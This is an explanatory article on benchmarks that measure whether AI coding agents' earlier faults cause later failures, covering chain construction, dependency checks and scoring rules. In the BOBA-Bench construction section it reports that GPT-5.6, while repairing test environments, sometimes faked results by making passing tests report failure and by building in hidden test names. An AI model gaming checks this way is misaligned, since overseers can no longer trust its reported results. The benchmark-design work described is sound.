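# Measuring whether AI coding agents build on their own earlier mistakes

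## What it means for a coding agent to build on its own mistakes

A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, is a language model together with software that lets it read, edit and run code. A developer asks for a change, for instance to make a program accept a new file format, and the agent works on its own until it reports that the change is done. The developer can also give it a series of requests on the same project without checking each change before asking for the next. From the second request on, the agent is working on code that it wrote itself, which may still contain its earlier mistakes. The question is whether those mistakes make later ones more likely. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2026, and they are hard to interpret because an agent's work can get worse over a long project for reasons unrelated to its earlier mistakes.

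### Agents, repositories and tests

The harness is the software around the model. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) describes it as connecting the model to tools, such as a command line and a file editor, and controlling what text the model receives at each step. Changing the harness can change what the same model can do, so "agent" always means the model and its harness together.

An agent works in a repository, the folder that holds a project's files and a record of every saved change to them. An evaluator can use that record to restore the project to a past date and start an agent from there. The state is the code as it stands when the agent receives a request. It is called the reference state if the human developers' own changes produced it. A chain is an ordered series of requests on one codebase.

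Evaluators grade the agent's code with tests, which are short programs that run the code on a known input and compare the result with the right answer. The agent never sees the hidden tests, which evaluators run once it has finished. Fail-to-pass tests check the new behaviour, so they fail before the change and should pass after it. Pass-to-pass tests check what the program could already do, so they should pass both before and after. For example, if the agent is asked to make a program read a new file format, a fail-to-pass test opens a file in the new format and a pass-to-pass test opens one in the old format.

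The agent has only the tests it can find in the repository or write itself, and it tends to submit once those pass. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) call a request a silent miss when the agent reports it as done but its hidden tests fail. A regression is a test that passed before a request and fails after it. They ran ten agents through chains of 20 requests and never told the agents how they had done. Agents had only a few silent misses per hundred requests, but all ten had some, and the agents never fixed most of the failures.

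### A running example

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, wrote 36 chains of their own, and one of them, code_search, shows well how an early decision comes back later. The agent has to write a command-line program that goes through a folder of source files and prints every place where the text matches a rule from a list. Five requests arrive in turn:

1. Search Python files for exact text or for regular expressions (a compact notation for text patterns).
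2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Search by the structure of the code, with placeholders such as $X that stand for any single element.
4. Add rules that select parts of the code, and automatic fixes.
5. Search Go, Rust and Java files too.

Each request starts a new conversation. The agent receives the new specification and the folder of code it left after the previous request, but no information about later requests. The specifications define only the command to type and the format of the output, so the agent chooses how to organise the code.

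At request 1, an agent might hard-code Python throughout the program: in the line that selects .py files, in the default for rules that name no language, and in the language label on each printed match. The specification permits this because Python is the only language at that point. Request 2 adds JavaScript and C++, so every one of those lines has to change. If the agent adds a JavaScript case and a C++ case beside each Python one, it will have to repeat the work at request 5, with three more languages and a larger program. An agent that had kept all language-specific details behind one common interface would have far less to rewrite both times.

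### Faults and bad designs

Hard-coding Python was a poor decision, but it was not an error at request 1, because the program did what the specification required. It helps to distinguish this kind of bad decision from an unnoticed fault.

Now suppose the same agent introduces a fault by misreading a detail of request 1. The specification defines the end of a match as the position immediately after its last character, but the agent's program prints the position of the last character. The agent's own tests are based on the same misreading, so they pass, and the agent reports the request as done. The hidden tests fail. In request 2, the JavaScript matches go through the same few lines of position code, so the new hidden tests also fail, even if the agent did everything specific to JavaScript correctly. Request 3 requires a start and an end for every placeholder, so the same fault can cause errors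 there too.

That case is invented, but Jin and colleagues document real ones. In a chain from the MONAI project, the developers' fix for an earlier bug had touched five files. The agent edited only the two named in the bug report, and a later test failed even though the agent had changed the right file in the right way. In a chain from the amaranth project, the agent rewrote three unrelated files. A later bug report concerned two of them, and all eight tests for that later bug failed. Among the later failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single shared file, omissions outnumbered excess edits by roughly nine to one. Some of those omissions are hard to blame on the agent because, as Jin and colleagues concede, an early bug report sometimes contains no hint of what a later test will need.

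Bad design is easier to see in code than to define. The *SlopCodeBench* blog post *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* shows several agents' solutions to code_search. By request 3, each agent had a function that looped through the rules and handled exact text and regular expressions, and the agent now had to add structural patterns. GPT-5.2-Codex kept the old loop, added a second one for the new rules, and ended with a function of more than 140 lines that builds the match record in four separate places. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max changed its old function to skip the new rules and handled them elsewhere, again with near-copies of the same record. Anyone who later changes the output format has to find every copy. Opus 4.5 did better, adding one new branch and a separate class for structural matching, though its program builds a new matcher for every rule on every file.

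Hidden tests expose the misplaced end position as soon as someone runs them, but they cannot expose the duplicated loops, because those work. A bad design can make a later request fail, or just make it slower and more expensive, but it has no effect if no later request touches the weak spot. For this reason Orlanski and colleagues score the structure of the code as well as its behaviour.

### The quantity to measure

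Say that an agent has got request *k* wrong and now receives request *k*+1. The carry-over effect is the difference between two probabilities:

*carry-over effect = P(agent fails request k+1 on its own broken state) − P(agent fails request k+1 on a sound state)*

Everything else stays the same on both sides, including the wording of the request, the model, the harness, the budget and the hidden tests. In code_search, an evaluator could have the agent add JavaScript and C++ support to the program with the wrong end positions fifty times, starting from the same code each time, and then do the same with a program whose positions are right. If the agent failed 20 of the first fifty attempts and 8 of the second fifty, the carry-over effect would be 40% minus 16%, or 24 percentage points. The repetition is necessary because agents vary from run to run, so a single failure on broken code and a single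 success on sound code could be luck.

Only failures on the new request count. The old Python tests were failing before request 2 arrived, and they will keep failing unless the agent happens to repair the position code. An evaluator who attributes these inherited failures to request 2 counts the same mistake twice.

A sound state can be either the developers' reference state or code that the agent wrote itself and that passed all its hidden tests. The choice matters because switching to the reference state both removes the mistake and changes who wrote the code. Cuadron and Gupta tried both kinds of sound state. Agents failed the same request 9 to 19 points more often on a state with a silent miss than on the developers' state. On their own code that had passed the hidden tests, they did about 1 point worse on average than on the developers' code. So most of the damage in those chains came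 from the mistakes, and very little came from an agent having written the code.

A passing program with a clumsy design counts as sound under this definition. The carry-over effect therefore measures only the harm from unnoticed faults. Measuring the harm from bad design requires a separate comparison between two passing programs.

Orlanski and colleagues object in principle to replacing the agent's code with reference code, arguing that this breaks the causal chain from early decisions to later problems. They are right for a benchmark meant to show how an agent deals with the consequences of its own choices. But estimating the carry-over effect requires comparing runs where the agent keeps its own code with runs where reference code replaces it. *SlopCodeBench* includes only the first kind, so its results alone cannot provide this estimate.

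### Why a falling success curve is not enough

In the intact arm, performance usually falls over successive steps. In *SlopCodeBench*, the share of steps at which the agent's program passed the core tests, which cover behaviour the specification states explicitly, dropped from 64.6% to 35.5% as the problems progressed. Such a drop is not necessarily due to earlier mistakes, since *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three possible causes.

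One is that a longer chain has more requests to get right. An agent that succeeds at each of four separate repairs 80% of the time will complete all four only about 41% of the time, even if no repair affects another. This affects any score for a whole chain, but not scores that treat each step separately, as the core tests do.

Later requests may also be inherently harder. Request 3 of code_search requires matching code by its structure, which is harder than checking a file's extension, and even a new agent starting from flawless code would fail it more often.

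The agent may also fail request 3 because of damage it did at requests 1 and 2. Only this last explanation involves building on mistakes. Damage in Peng and colleagues' sense can also carry over through a long, cluttered conversation, so many of these experiments start a new conversation for each request.

*ChainSWE* shows how useful a second test condition is. Jin and colleagues ran every agent on chains of mostly three bugs, both on the agent's own accumulating code and on the reference state. On the reference state, GPT-5.5 fixed 61.2% of first bugs, 70.4% of second bugs and 75.9% of third bugs, so the later bugs were, if anything, easier. On its own code, it fixed 62.5%, 40.5% and 28.2%. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain the drop, and neither does the number of bugs, since each bug is scored separately. The remaining explanation is the state of the code. However, the drop probably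 overstates the carry-over effect, because a bug counts as fixed only if all its tests pass, and a test that an earlier patch broke can fail again at the next bug.

Cuadron and Gupta found that the failure rate on the next request rose by 18 points on average after a silent miss, partly because requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. They could tell only because they also gave the agents the same requests on the developers' version of the code.

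Papers also use "compound" for two different effects. Peng and colleagues use "error compounding" to mean that a longer task has more steps to get right, and Cuadron and Gupta likewise write of a failure rate "compounded" over twenty requests. Jin and colleagues write that difficulty "compounds" with depth, but they mean harm from the agent's own earlier edits. The sentence "errors compound over long tasks" could therefore mean either, and the two effects call for different remedies. If the trouble is only the number of requests, a repair between requests helps only the request it repairs, whereas if mistakes spread, it also protects later requests.

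From here on, "accumulation" means the drop in whole-chain success that comes only from having more requests to get right. The "carry-over effect" means the harm an earlier mistake does to a later request, whatever term a paper uses for it.

### Where the idea comes from

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the problems caused by working code that is badly arranged. The metaphor comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), which describes a financial program that Cunningham's team grew step by step from a prototype. He wrote that "shipping first time code is like going into debt". He argued that a little debt speeds development if a rewrite soon pays it back, but otherwise every minute spent on the not-quite-right code counts as interest. He meant code that "may work fine" and satisfy the customer, rather than code with bugs, and warned that enough of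 it leaves a program nobody can master. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, later extended the metaphor beyond first-time code.

The mathematics of how errors spread comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on the learner's errors that grows with the square of the task's length. It grows this fast because the learner's own actions determine which situations it meets next. Suppose the learner errs with probability *ε* at each step while it stays in situations like the expert's. If each error affected only one step, the learner would make about *εT* errors in *T* steps. In the worst case, though, a single error takes the learner somewhere the expert never went, and it then errs at every remaining step. An error at step 1 can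 then mean *T* errors, an error at step 2 can mean *T* − 1, and the expected total comes to roughly *εT*²/2. With a 1% error rate and 20 steps, that is up to 2.1 errors, compared with 0.2 if errors were independent. This upper limit assumes a learner that never recovers, so it doesn't show how often coding agents do.

In 2023, Muru Zhang and colleagues described snowballing hallucinations, in which a language model commits to a wrong answer and then makes further false statements to support it within the same reply. The model can identify some of these statements as false when asked about them separately. In a later experiment, summarised by Peng and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues kept the format of a model's earlier outputs fixed and varied how many of them were wrong. The model was more accurate at the next step when fewer of its earlier outputs were wrong. A coding agent's mistakes also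 remain in the files it works on, even if the evaluator deletes the whole conversation.

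## Building a chain of tasks in which earlier code matters

Whether an earlier mistake can cause harm later depends on how the evaluator builds the chain of tasks. The evaluator decides where the requests come from, whether they depend on one another, how much of the program's structure they dictate, and what happens when the agent gets one wrong. The 2026 benchmarks differ on all four points, largely because their builders wanted to answer different questions.

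### Where the requests come from

Writing the requests by hand gives the most control. The 36 handwritten problems of SlopCodeBench have three to eight requests each, 196 in total. Orlanski and colleagues discarded drafts that did not test a design decision or that a leading agent could solve in one go, then ran agents on the rest to find ambiguous tests. In code_search, hard-coded Python causes problems at requests 2 and 5 by design. Each of the 26 tasks in *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has at least one request that corrects earlier behaviour and one that conflicts with it. The benchmark also has a reference solution for each of its 227 requests, so an evaluator can start any later request from sound code. Writing requests by hand takes a lot of labour, so these sets stay small, and the requests follow their writers' idea of how a program grows.

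The history of a real project provides requests that somebody needed, tests for them, and a working solution at every point. Cuadron and Gupta built BOBA-Bench by cutting 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 Python projects. Models may have seen such public code in training. Orlanski and colleagues object that an agent starting from human-built code never has to deal with the consequences of its own early design decisions. This objection is weaker when the starting code is small. In the median BOBA-Bench chain, the developers' 20 changes nearly double the size of the program, so an agent near the end has written roughly half the code it is working on.

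Benchmark builders have to divide a project's history into requests, and they disagree about where to divide it. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) reject both single commits (saved changes) and whole releases as units in *SWE-Milestone*, a benchmark that some papers cite as EvoClaw. Single commits are too uneven, since many only fix a typo, and whole releases combine hundreds of commits and hide which changes depended on others. Their pipeline uses language-model agents to group commits into milestones, each a coherent piece of functionality, and it produced 98 milestones from seven projects in five programming languages. *SWE-Chain* (2026) defends using releases because they are the points at which maintainers ship something. It has 12 chains, with 155 upgrades of nine Python packages.

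Small requests make the carry-over effect easier to measure, because the comparison needs some states with a mistake and some without. An upgrade in SWE-Chain bundles about eleven requirements, and agents passed fewer than half of the upgrade tests on average, so few upgrades can leave a state without a mistake. The median request in BOBA-Bench changes 73 lines and has two fail-to-pass tests, so agents produce many states of both kinds.

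*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows a single feature through successive versions. In one example, the first request adds a command that starts a run, the second adds a command that starts a run and waits for it to finish, and the third lets both commands accept files. The benchmark has 73 such features, with 263 requests in four programming languages. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) often takes its sequence from a published standard. One of its 69 tasks is to update a Lua interpreter written in Java from version 5.1 of the language to version 5.5. Lua's official documents serve as the specification and its official test suites as the tests, so the two are less likely to conflict. However, few kinds of software have such a standard.

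Jin and colleagues built ChainSWE almost entirely from existing parts. They pooled bug-fixing tasks from six older benchmarks, sorted them by date within each project, and joined bugs whose fixes apply one after another. After filtering, they had 100 chains with 304 bugs. They wanted bugs that an agent can fix when nothing has gone wrong before, so they kept a chain only if the model Qwen3.7-Max fixed more than half of its bugs from the reference state. This makes sense, but it favours bugs that are easy specifically from the reference state, which is one side of the comparison, so the measured gap may be somewhat too large. Qwen3.7-Max was not among the seven models they evaluated; including it would have made the bias worse.

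### Checking that later requests depend on earlier ones

Peng and colleagues distinguish two measures of a chain's length. Work exposure is the number of separately checkable requests, and dependency depth is the number of requests on the longest path in which each request depends on the one before. A hundred unrelated renames have a work exposure of 100 but a dependency depth of 1. A migration that changes a database's layout, then the storage code, then the programming interface and finally the client program has a work exposure and a dependency depth of 4. An error in the database layout can cause errors in every later step of the migration, whereas an error in one rename doesn't affect the others. Both measures depend on how the evaluator divides the work into requests, so a benchmark should report both, along with the rule used to divide it.

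Cuadron and Gupta derive a chain's depth from the developers' own changes. Their main rule is that a request depends on an earlier one if its patch or tests mention a function or class that the earlier one introduced, or import a module that it created. Of the requests after the first in each chain, 73% depend on at least one earlier request. The longest path of dependencies in a chain has a median of 6 links, out of a possible 19. Cuadron and Gupta warn that a chain of 20 requests is therefore much shallower than its length suggests.

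A looser rule makes later requests look much more dependent on earlier ones. If two patches only have to edit the same file, 98% of later requests in BOBA-Bench count as depending on an earlier one, and the median depth rises to 18. But two patches can edit the same file without either needing the other. Jin and colleagues use a fairly loose filter of this kind, which discards a chain only if its bug fixes have no files, functions or classes in common. They then replay the developers' fixes in order and run the tests. This shows that the chain works, but not that a later fix needed an earlier one.

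Dependence on earlier requests falls slowly with distance. In BOBA-Bench, 29% of requests use something introduced by the request immediately before them, and 21% use something introduced exactly ten requests back. If the carry-over effect is measured only on the next request, the average mixes strongly exposed requests with barely exposed ones, because most next requests use nothing new from the request that went wrong, though they may still edit the same file. The measurement also misses some of the damage, which surfaces much later.

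Deng and colleagues check dependence partly by running the code. They record which changed lines build on which earlier lines, and have agents look for functions that call one another. Then they rebuild the project by applying the commits in an order that their dependency graph allows. If a commit does not apply, a link is usually missing, and they add it. The 98 milestones have 109 links, and milestones with no link between them can be done in any order. Following the original commit order would have implied many dependencies that did not exist.

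For *FEATUREARC*, Wang and colleagues first tried to make chains by splitting one feature request into stages, but they report that the stages behaved largely like independent tasks. They then searched project histories for commits that share code, files or imports, and used a language model to check that every stage extends the same user-facing feature. On average, 54% of the files that the developers changed at a later stage had already changed at an earlier one.

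An agent may organise the program differently from the developers, so a dependency in the developers' code may not exist in the agent's. Wang and colleagues also examined their agents' changes and found that 53% to 58% of the files the agents changed at later stages were files they had changed before. Other evaluators could easily repeat this check, because it requires only the saved changes from each run.

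### How much of the program's structure to prescribe

Hidden tests need a way to run the agent's code, which limits how freely the agent can organise it. Orlanski and colleagues can leave the organisation of code_search to the agent because they test programs only from outside, by running a command or calling a web interface. If request 1 had instead specified a function that takes a file, a language and a list of rules, an agent that followed the instruction could hardly have hard-coded Python throughout, and the weakness that makes requests 2 and 5 interesting would have disappeared.

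This freedom means that task designers must either define the output exactly or write tests that ignore harmless differences, such as the order of fields. They also cannot reuse a real project's tests, because most of them call particular functions by name.

Wang and colleagues use the developers' tests, so they add an interface contract to every specification, listing the names, parameters, constants and error messages that the tests rely on. Without it, an agent that wrote a correct function called run_and_wait would fail a test that calls runAndWait. Even with contracts, the test program did not compile in 18% of the stages where agents failed the tests of new behaviour, most often because of a mismatched interface. But about three-quarters of the missing names were in a specification that the agent had already received, so the agent is responsible for most of these failures.

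A contract fixes part of the design in advance, including where one piece of the program ends and the next begins, so the agent has fewer chances to design badly. A benchmark with contracts will therefore tend to understate the harm from bad design. Contracts are more useful for measuring unnoticed faults, because the evaluator has to run the same tests on the agent's code and the reference code, and both must provide whatever the tests call. An evaluator interested in the carry-over effect should either accept contracts or test from outside as Zeng and colleagues do, and leave the structure open only when measuring design.

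The source material for a specification also matters. Deng and colleagues had a language model draft each specification from the developers' patch, then adjusted it to fit the tests and asked human experts to check that it did not give away the implementation. In *SWE-Chain*, the model wrote specifications from release notes and code changes. Cuadron and Gupta gave the specification writer the tests instead of the developers' code, which removes one way for the developers' design to leak into the request.

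An agent can also learn the expected structure from tests left in the repository. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) deletes all test files before the first request because they often spell out the project's conventions. Cuadron and Gupta measured the effect of this leak by comparing runs in which the developers' tests for earlier requests were visible with runs in which they were hidden. For GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, visible tests raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 points. The gain was about the same on agent-written code as on the developers' code, so in this experiment visible tests inflated the success rates but hardly changed the difference between the two.

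### What happens after a failed request

When the agent's code is faulty, the evaluator can continue the chain with that code, stop the chain, or reset the code to a sound state. For example, if the agent finishes request 1 in code_search with the wrong end positions, the evaluator can issue request 2 on that program, never issue it, or issue it on the reference program.

Most benchmarks let the agent continue after it fails a step, as happens in practice when nobody checks the work. Zeng and colleagues, for example, grade every step of a task even if the agent scored zero on an earlier one. This shows how well an agent does when it works unchecked, and it produces the broken states needed to study how mistakes carry over. Used alone, though, this approach can't separate later failures caused by earlier mistakes from those caused by the difficulty of the later steps.

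Shen and colleagues stop testing an agent at its first failure and score every later request as zero. They argue that continuing would test two abilities at once, keeping a working program working and recovering from a broken one, and they want to measure only the first. Cuadron and Gupta note that StaminaBench, a test by Sobal and colleagues with up to 100 turns, also stops at the first failure. This rule shows clearly how long an agent can keep a program fully correct. But it makes it impossible to estimate the carry-over effect, because no agent ever receives a request on code that has failed its tests.

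The zeros can also mislead a reader. An agent might have a 90% chance of passing each of ten requests, whatever happened before. In a single attempt under the stopping rule, it would earn credit for about 59% of the requests on average, without any mistake having spread. EvoCode-Bench also reports a score for single requests that each start from the reference state. For most agents, this score is 22 to 40 points higher than the stop-at-failure score. Some of that gap must come from requests the agents never received, even though Shen and colleagues reduce the effect by counting the best of four attempts.

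Resetting measures only how hard each request is when all the earlier code is correct. Jin and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both run this condition alongside one in which the agent continues from its own code. But the second condition mixes requests that follow a success with requests that follow a failure. To estimate the carry-over effect, an evaluator has to save the code after every request, find each request the agent failed, and repeat the next request on correct code.

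Cuadron and Gupta add a fourth option, which is to let the agent retry each request until its code passes the hidden tests, so that the sound code is the agent's own. Depending on the model, the agent never produced such code in 40 to 64 of the 140 projects. Losing these projects means the comparison provides little evidence about the hardest ones.

The SWE-CI benchmark, described in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), also has an agent continue from earlier code, but it isn't suitable here. One agent looks at the failing tests and writes new requirements, and a second agent carries them out. They repeat this until the tests pass or they reach a limit. A mistake by the second agent changes its next request, so the evaluator cannot hold the request constant while changing the code the agent starts from.

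### The conversation and the feedback

When each request starts a new conversation, an earlier mistake can affect later work mainly through the code. *SWE-Chain* also gives a practical reason for this setting, which is that developers often return to a project after some time away, without the old discussion in front of them. It moves earlier specifications out of the agent's reach as well, because a leftover file can serve as memory too. In one continuous conversation, the agent may remember why it wrote something or keep relying on a wrong conclusion from an earlier request. Wang and colleagues chose a continuous conversation because it resembles a user who keeps asking the same agent for extensions. Jin and colleagues tested both settings.

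What the agent hears about its results matters at least as much. Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of delegation, which are easiest to see with the faulty end positions in code_search:

- At L1, the user explains the repair: the end position should be one higher, so add one before printing it.
- At L2, the user points out the failing behaviour: the end positions in the output are wrong.
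- At L3, the user says only that request 1 failed.
- At L4, the user says nothing about request 1 and sends request 2.

Only L4 leaves the agent to discover its own mistake. At the other levels the user reports the fault, and if the agent then repairs it, request 2 starts from sound code, with no mistake to carry over. Wang and colleagues built *FEATUREARC* for L4 because Tencent's internal tests had covered only L1 to L3. The lower levels are still useful as a treatment, since an evaluator can compare L4 with L3 on the same chain to measure how much a bare report of failure helps.

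*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) includes such a comparison in its protocol. In the first condition, the agent receives all the requirements at the start. In the second, it receives them one at a time. In the third, it also receives messages that describe up to two problems as a user might see them, such as a command that returns the wrong result, and it may revise its work at most twice before the next requirement arrives. This third condition corresponds roughly to L2. Comparing the first two conditions shows how learning the requirements late affects the agent's performance, and comparing the last two shows how much feedback helps.

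SWE-STEPS, by Shastry and colleagues, returns test feedback after every stage, according to Wang and colleagues. SWE-Chain gives agents one chance to repair their code if the tests cannot run at all, for example because an import fails. This repair is fair to an agent that made a trivial slip, but it also removes some of the breakage that would have affected the next release.

| Benchmark | After a failure | Conversation | What the agent hears |
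|---|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | Carries on | New for each request | Nothing |
| BOBA-Bench (main run) | Carries on | New for each request | Nothing |
| SWE-Chain | Carries on | New for each request | Errors that stop the tests from running, with one repair |
| FeatureArc | Carries on | One throughout | Nothing |
| ChainSWE | Carries on or resets | Both versions | Nothing |
| EvoCode-Bench (main score) | Stops | One throughout | Nothing, though a new request implies a pass |

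### From commits to a sealed image: how BOBA-Bench came about

Cuadron and Gupta's construction is a good worked example because they describe it in unusual detail, including what went wrong. They started with Python projects for which other researchers had already published working test environments. A program goes through each project's commits from oldest to newest and collects changes until they include both source files and test files. The changed tests become the hidden tests, and the remaining changes become the reference patch.

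The program then runs the project's tests three times without the reference patch and three times with it. The repetition excludes tests that pass or fail at random. If the patch doesn't make at least one failing test pass, the program merges the bundle into the next one so that the history has no gaps. This process produced 25,519 usable requests in 1,491 projects. A chain needs 20 usable requests in a row, and that condition alone cut the main pool from 14,921 requests to 6,316.

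A language model, usually a version of Claude Opus, wrote the specifications. It received the commit messages, any linked discussions and the changed tests, but never the reference patch. It was instructed to name the modules and functions that the tests call, to describe the required behaviour without explaining how to achieve it, to leave out anything the tests do not check, and not to mention the tests themselves.

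A model can easily leave out a detail that the tests require, and an agent would then fail through no fault of its own. To find such cases, Cuadron and Gupta had other agents try to solve the requests using only the specification and the developers' code from just before the change. Claude Opus 4.8 tried each of the 14,921 requests in the main pool eight times and solved 58% of them at least once. GPT-5.6 then tried the requests Opus had never solved and added another 5%.

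Failure in this exercise did not disqualify a request, because the request might just be hard. Two models checked each unsolved specification against its tests for missing behaviour. If they found a gap in a request that could still become part of a chain, a model rewrote the text. Cuadron and Gupta kept requests with no gaps as "hard but fair". In the finished benchmark, the two models had solved 78% of the specifications between them, and about 20% were solved by neither.

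Three models from different companies then audited the 439 chains that remained possible. They read each specification alongside the code and the hidden tests, and judged whether a competent engineer could satisfy the tests from the specification alone. They went through each chain in order and had to judge each request before seeing the next, so that they could not use later requests to fill gaps in earlier ones. A specification passed only if all three models accepted exactly the same wording.

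The reviewers agreed at once on 75% of the specifications, and models rewrote most of the others until they passed, leaving 62 in dispute. Removing those 62 meant dropping another 560 requests, because each gap breaks a run and leaves pieces shorter than 20. A weakness of the audit is that the writers and reviewers were all language models that had seen the hidden tests. A reader who already knows what the tests require may not notice that the specification leaves it out. Cuadron and Gupta planned a human review of 80 requests but had not done it when they published.

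Each chain also needs an environment in which all 20 of its states run, packed into a single file called an image. The acceptance check, which uses no model, applies the developers' 20 patches in order and requires every hidden test to pass at every state. Of the 397 environments left after the audit, 225 passed immediately. GPT-5.6 repaired another 167, but some of these repairs were tricks. In some images, added code reported a passing test as failing, to fake the required change from failing to passing. Others had the names of hidden tests built in. Cuadron and Gupta dropped 32 environments for this reason and moved the grading into a separate container, which receives nothing from the agent except its saved changes.

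Sealing the image keeps the agent from seeing later versions of the project. A project's stored history normally contains every later commit, so an agent working on request 3 could look up the answer to request 15. Cuadron and Gupta rebuilt the history so that it ends where the chain begins, removed leftover build files and version labels that pointed to later releases, and cut off network access.

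Further checks reduced the set to 280 chains, and the last check matters most for the carry-over effect. It removed 14 chains in which a hidden test relied on a detail of the developers' earlier solution that no specification had mentioned, so an agent's code could be correct and still fail. In these chains, a model had failed the test when it built on its own earlier code and passed when it built on the developers' code, which is the same pattern a carried-over mistake would produce. Cuadron and Gupta found these chains only after the evaluation runs.

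## Scoring each step so that a failure is counted once

If an agent introduces a fault at request 2 and never repairs it, the evaluator may also record failures at requests 3, 4 and 5. This happens when the evaluator reruns the tests from earlier requests, as many benchmarks do because users expect old features to keep working. One mistake then appears to have caused three more, although the agent made only one. To find out whether mistakes lead to new ones, the evaluator has to count each failure only at the request where it first appears.

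### One fault, recorded once or four times

In code_search, the specification for request 2 lists nine new file extensions, three for JavaScript and six for C++. Suppose the agent forgets one of them, .hxx, so a hidden test that searches an .hxx file fails. No later test uses an .hxx file, and the agent does everything else correctly but never notices the omission. Two scoring rules give different records:

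| Request | New tests | Old tests | Cumulative rule: all tests so far must pass | New-failure rule: nothing new may fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All pass | None yet | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | One fails | All pass | Fail | Fail |
| 3 | All pass | One still fails | Fail | Pass |
| 4 | All pass | One still fails | Fail | Pass |
| 5 | All pass | One still fails | Fail | Pass |

The cumulative rule records four failures, and the new-failure rule records one. The cumulative count also depends on timing, since an unrepaired fault counts five times if the agent introduces it at request 1 but once if at request 5.

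The cumulative rule can make a steady agent appear to get worse. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of introducing a fault at each request, whatever happened before, and never repairs anything. Under the cumulative rule, its failure rate is 10% at request 1, 19% at request 2 and 41% at request 5. Under the new-failure rule, it stays at 10%.

The new-failure rule excludes only old tests that fail again. If request 3 had a new hidden test for a structural pattern in an .hxx file, failing that test would still count, which is necessary for measuring the carry-over effect.

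### Five outcomes to record

At each request, Cuadron and Gupta run the same tests on the code the agent received and on the code it submitted. Comparing the two results gives five possible outcomes:

- Clean pass: every test passes on the submitted code.
- Silent miss: a new test fails.
- Regression: an old test passed on the received code and fails on the submitted code.
- Inherited failure only: the new tests pass and nothing has broken, but an old test was failing and still fails.
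- Repair: an old test was failing and now passes.

In the .hxx example, the outcomes are a clean pass, a silent miss and then three inherited failures. If the agent happened to add .hxx while listing the extensions for Go, Rust and Java, request 5 would be both a repair and a clean pass. An agent can also repair an old failure while failing a new test, so it is best to save every test result and assign the labels afterwards.

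When the requirements change, evaluators have to stop requiring some old tests to pass. Request 1 of code_search tells the agent to ignore every file that isn't Python, so a test might check that the program finds nothing in a .js file. From request 2 on, a correct program fails that test, and an evaluator who still required it to pass would record a regression even though the agent had followed instructions. This is common in real projects. By the end of a BOBA-Bench chain, the developers' own later changes have overridden about a quarter of the earlier tests of new behaviour. Cuadron and Gupta still record the results of the overridden tests but don't require them to pass.

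The grader also needs a rule for tests that produce no result. BOBA-Bench counts a test as failed if the program skips it, or if it crashes or disappears. Otherwise an agent could remove a regression from its score by deleting the test. If an agent crashes partway through a problem, Orlanski and colleagues score all the remaining requests as zero. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but an estimate of how mistakes spread should exclude these zeros because the agent never attempted the work.

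The score should count requests with a new failure rather than failing tests, because one fault can fail dozens of tests. On the first attempts at BOBA-Bench, Claude Opus 5 had a new failure on 310 requests and Claude Opus 5.5 on 235, a ratio of about 1.3. Counting separate failed tests raises the ratio to about 2.5, with 1,112 for Opus 5 and 437 for Opus 5.5.

### How much the rule matters in practice

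Cuadron and Gupta classified all 55,545 graded requests from the first attempts of their ten agents:

| Outcome | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Clean pass | 73.0% |
| New failure, no inherited failure | 5.2% |
| New failure and inherited failure | 3.4% |
| Inherited failure only | 18.3% |

A cumulative rule therefore fails 27% of requests, but only 8.6% of all requests had a new failure. In about two-thirds of the requests the rule fails, the agent did what was asked and broke nothing.

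The paper's own summary figures differ even more. The paper gives a failure rate of 3% to 6% per request, depending on the model, but its main results table implies that agents did not complete 16% to 34% of requests. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things.

The 3% to 6% is the chance that the next request brings the first silent miss or regression in a chain with no failures so far. After that first failure, the chain no longer counts towards this figure. The 16% to 34% is the share of all requests, across every chain, that were not complete, and a request is complete only if no new or earlier failure remains. One table caption defines completion without mentioning inherited failures, but the grading rules include them, and the numbers fit only if they count. Opus 5.5 had a new failure at 4.2% of requests, so if only new failures counted, it would have completed about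 96% of requests instead of the reported 84%.

Confusing the two figures leads to bad predictions. If Opus 5.5 had an 84% chance of getting each request right, only about 3% of its 20-request chains would be free of failures, but 56% were.

The rate of new failures over all requests is the useful measure for studying how mistakes spread. It ranged from 4.2% for Opus 5.5 to 12.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, and an evaluator can split it by whether the agent started from sound or broken code. The other two figures are unsuitable because the lower one leaves out everything after the first mistake and the higher one counts old mistakes again.

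### What the published scores measure

The three benchmarks below publish eight main scores in total. The scores differ in whether they count an unrepaired fault again at later requests and whether they detect new damage to existing behaviour.

| Score | What it requires | Repeats old failures? | Detects regressions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench strict | All tests so far pass at this request | Yes | Yes |
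| SlopCodeBench isolated | All new tests pass at this request | No | No |
| SlopCodeBench core | The new tests of explicitly stated behaviour pass | No | No |
| BOBA-Bench pass@1 | All tests pass after request 20 | No, one verdict per chain | Only if still unrepaired |
| BOBA-Bench strict pass@1 | Every request passes its new tests and nothing ever breaks | No, one verdict per chain | Yes |
| BOBA-Bench regression rate | Counts attempts in which a passing test ever broke | No, one verdict per chain | Yes |
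| FeatureArc stage gate | The stage's tests of new and existing behaviour pass | Sometimes | If the stage's tests cover them |
| FeatureArc chain gate | Tests of the whole feature pass on the final code | No, one verdict per chain | Only if still unrepaired |

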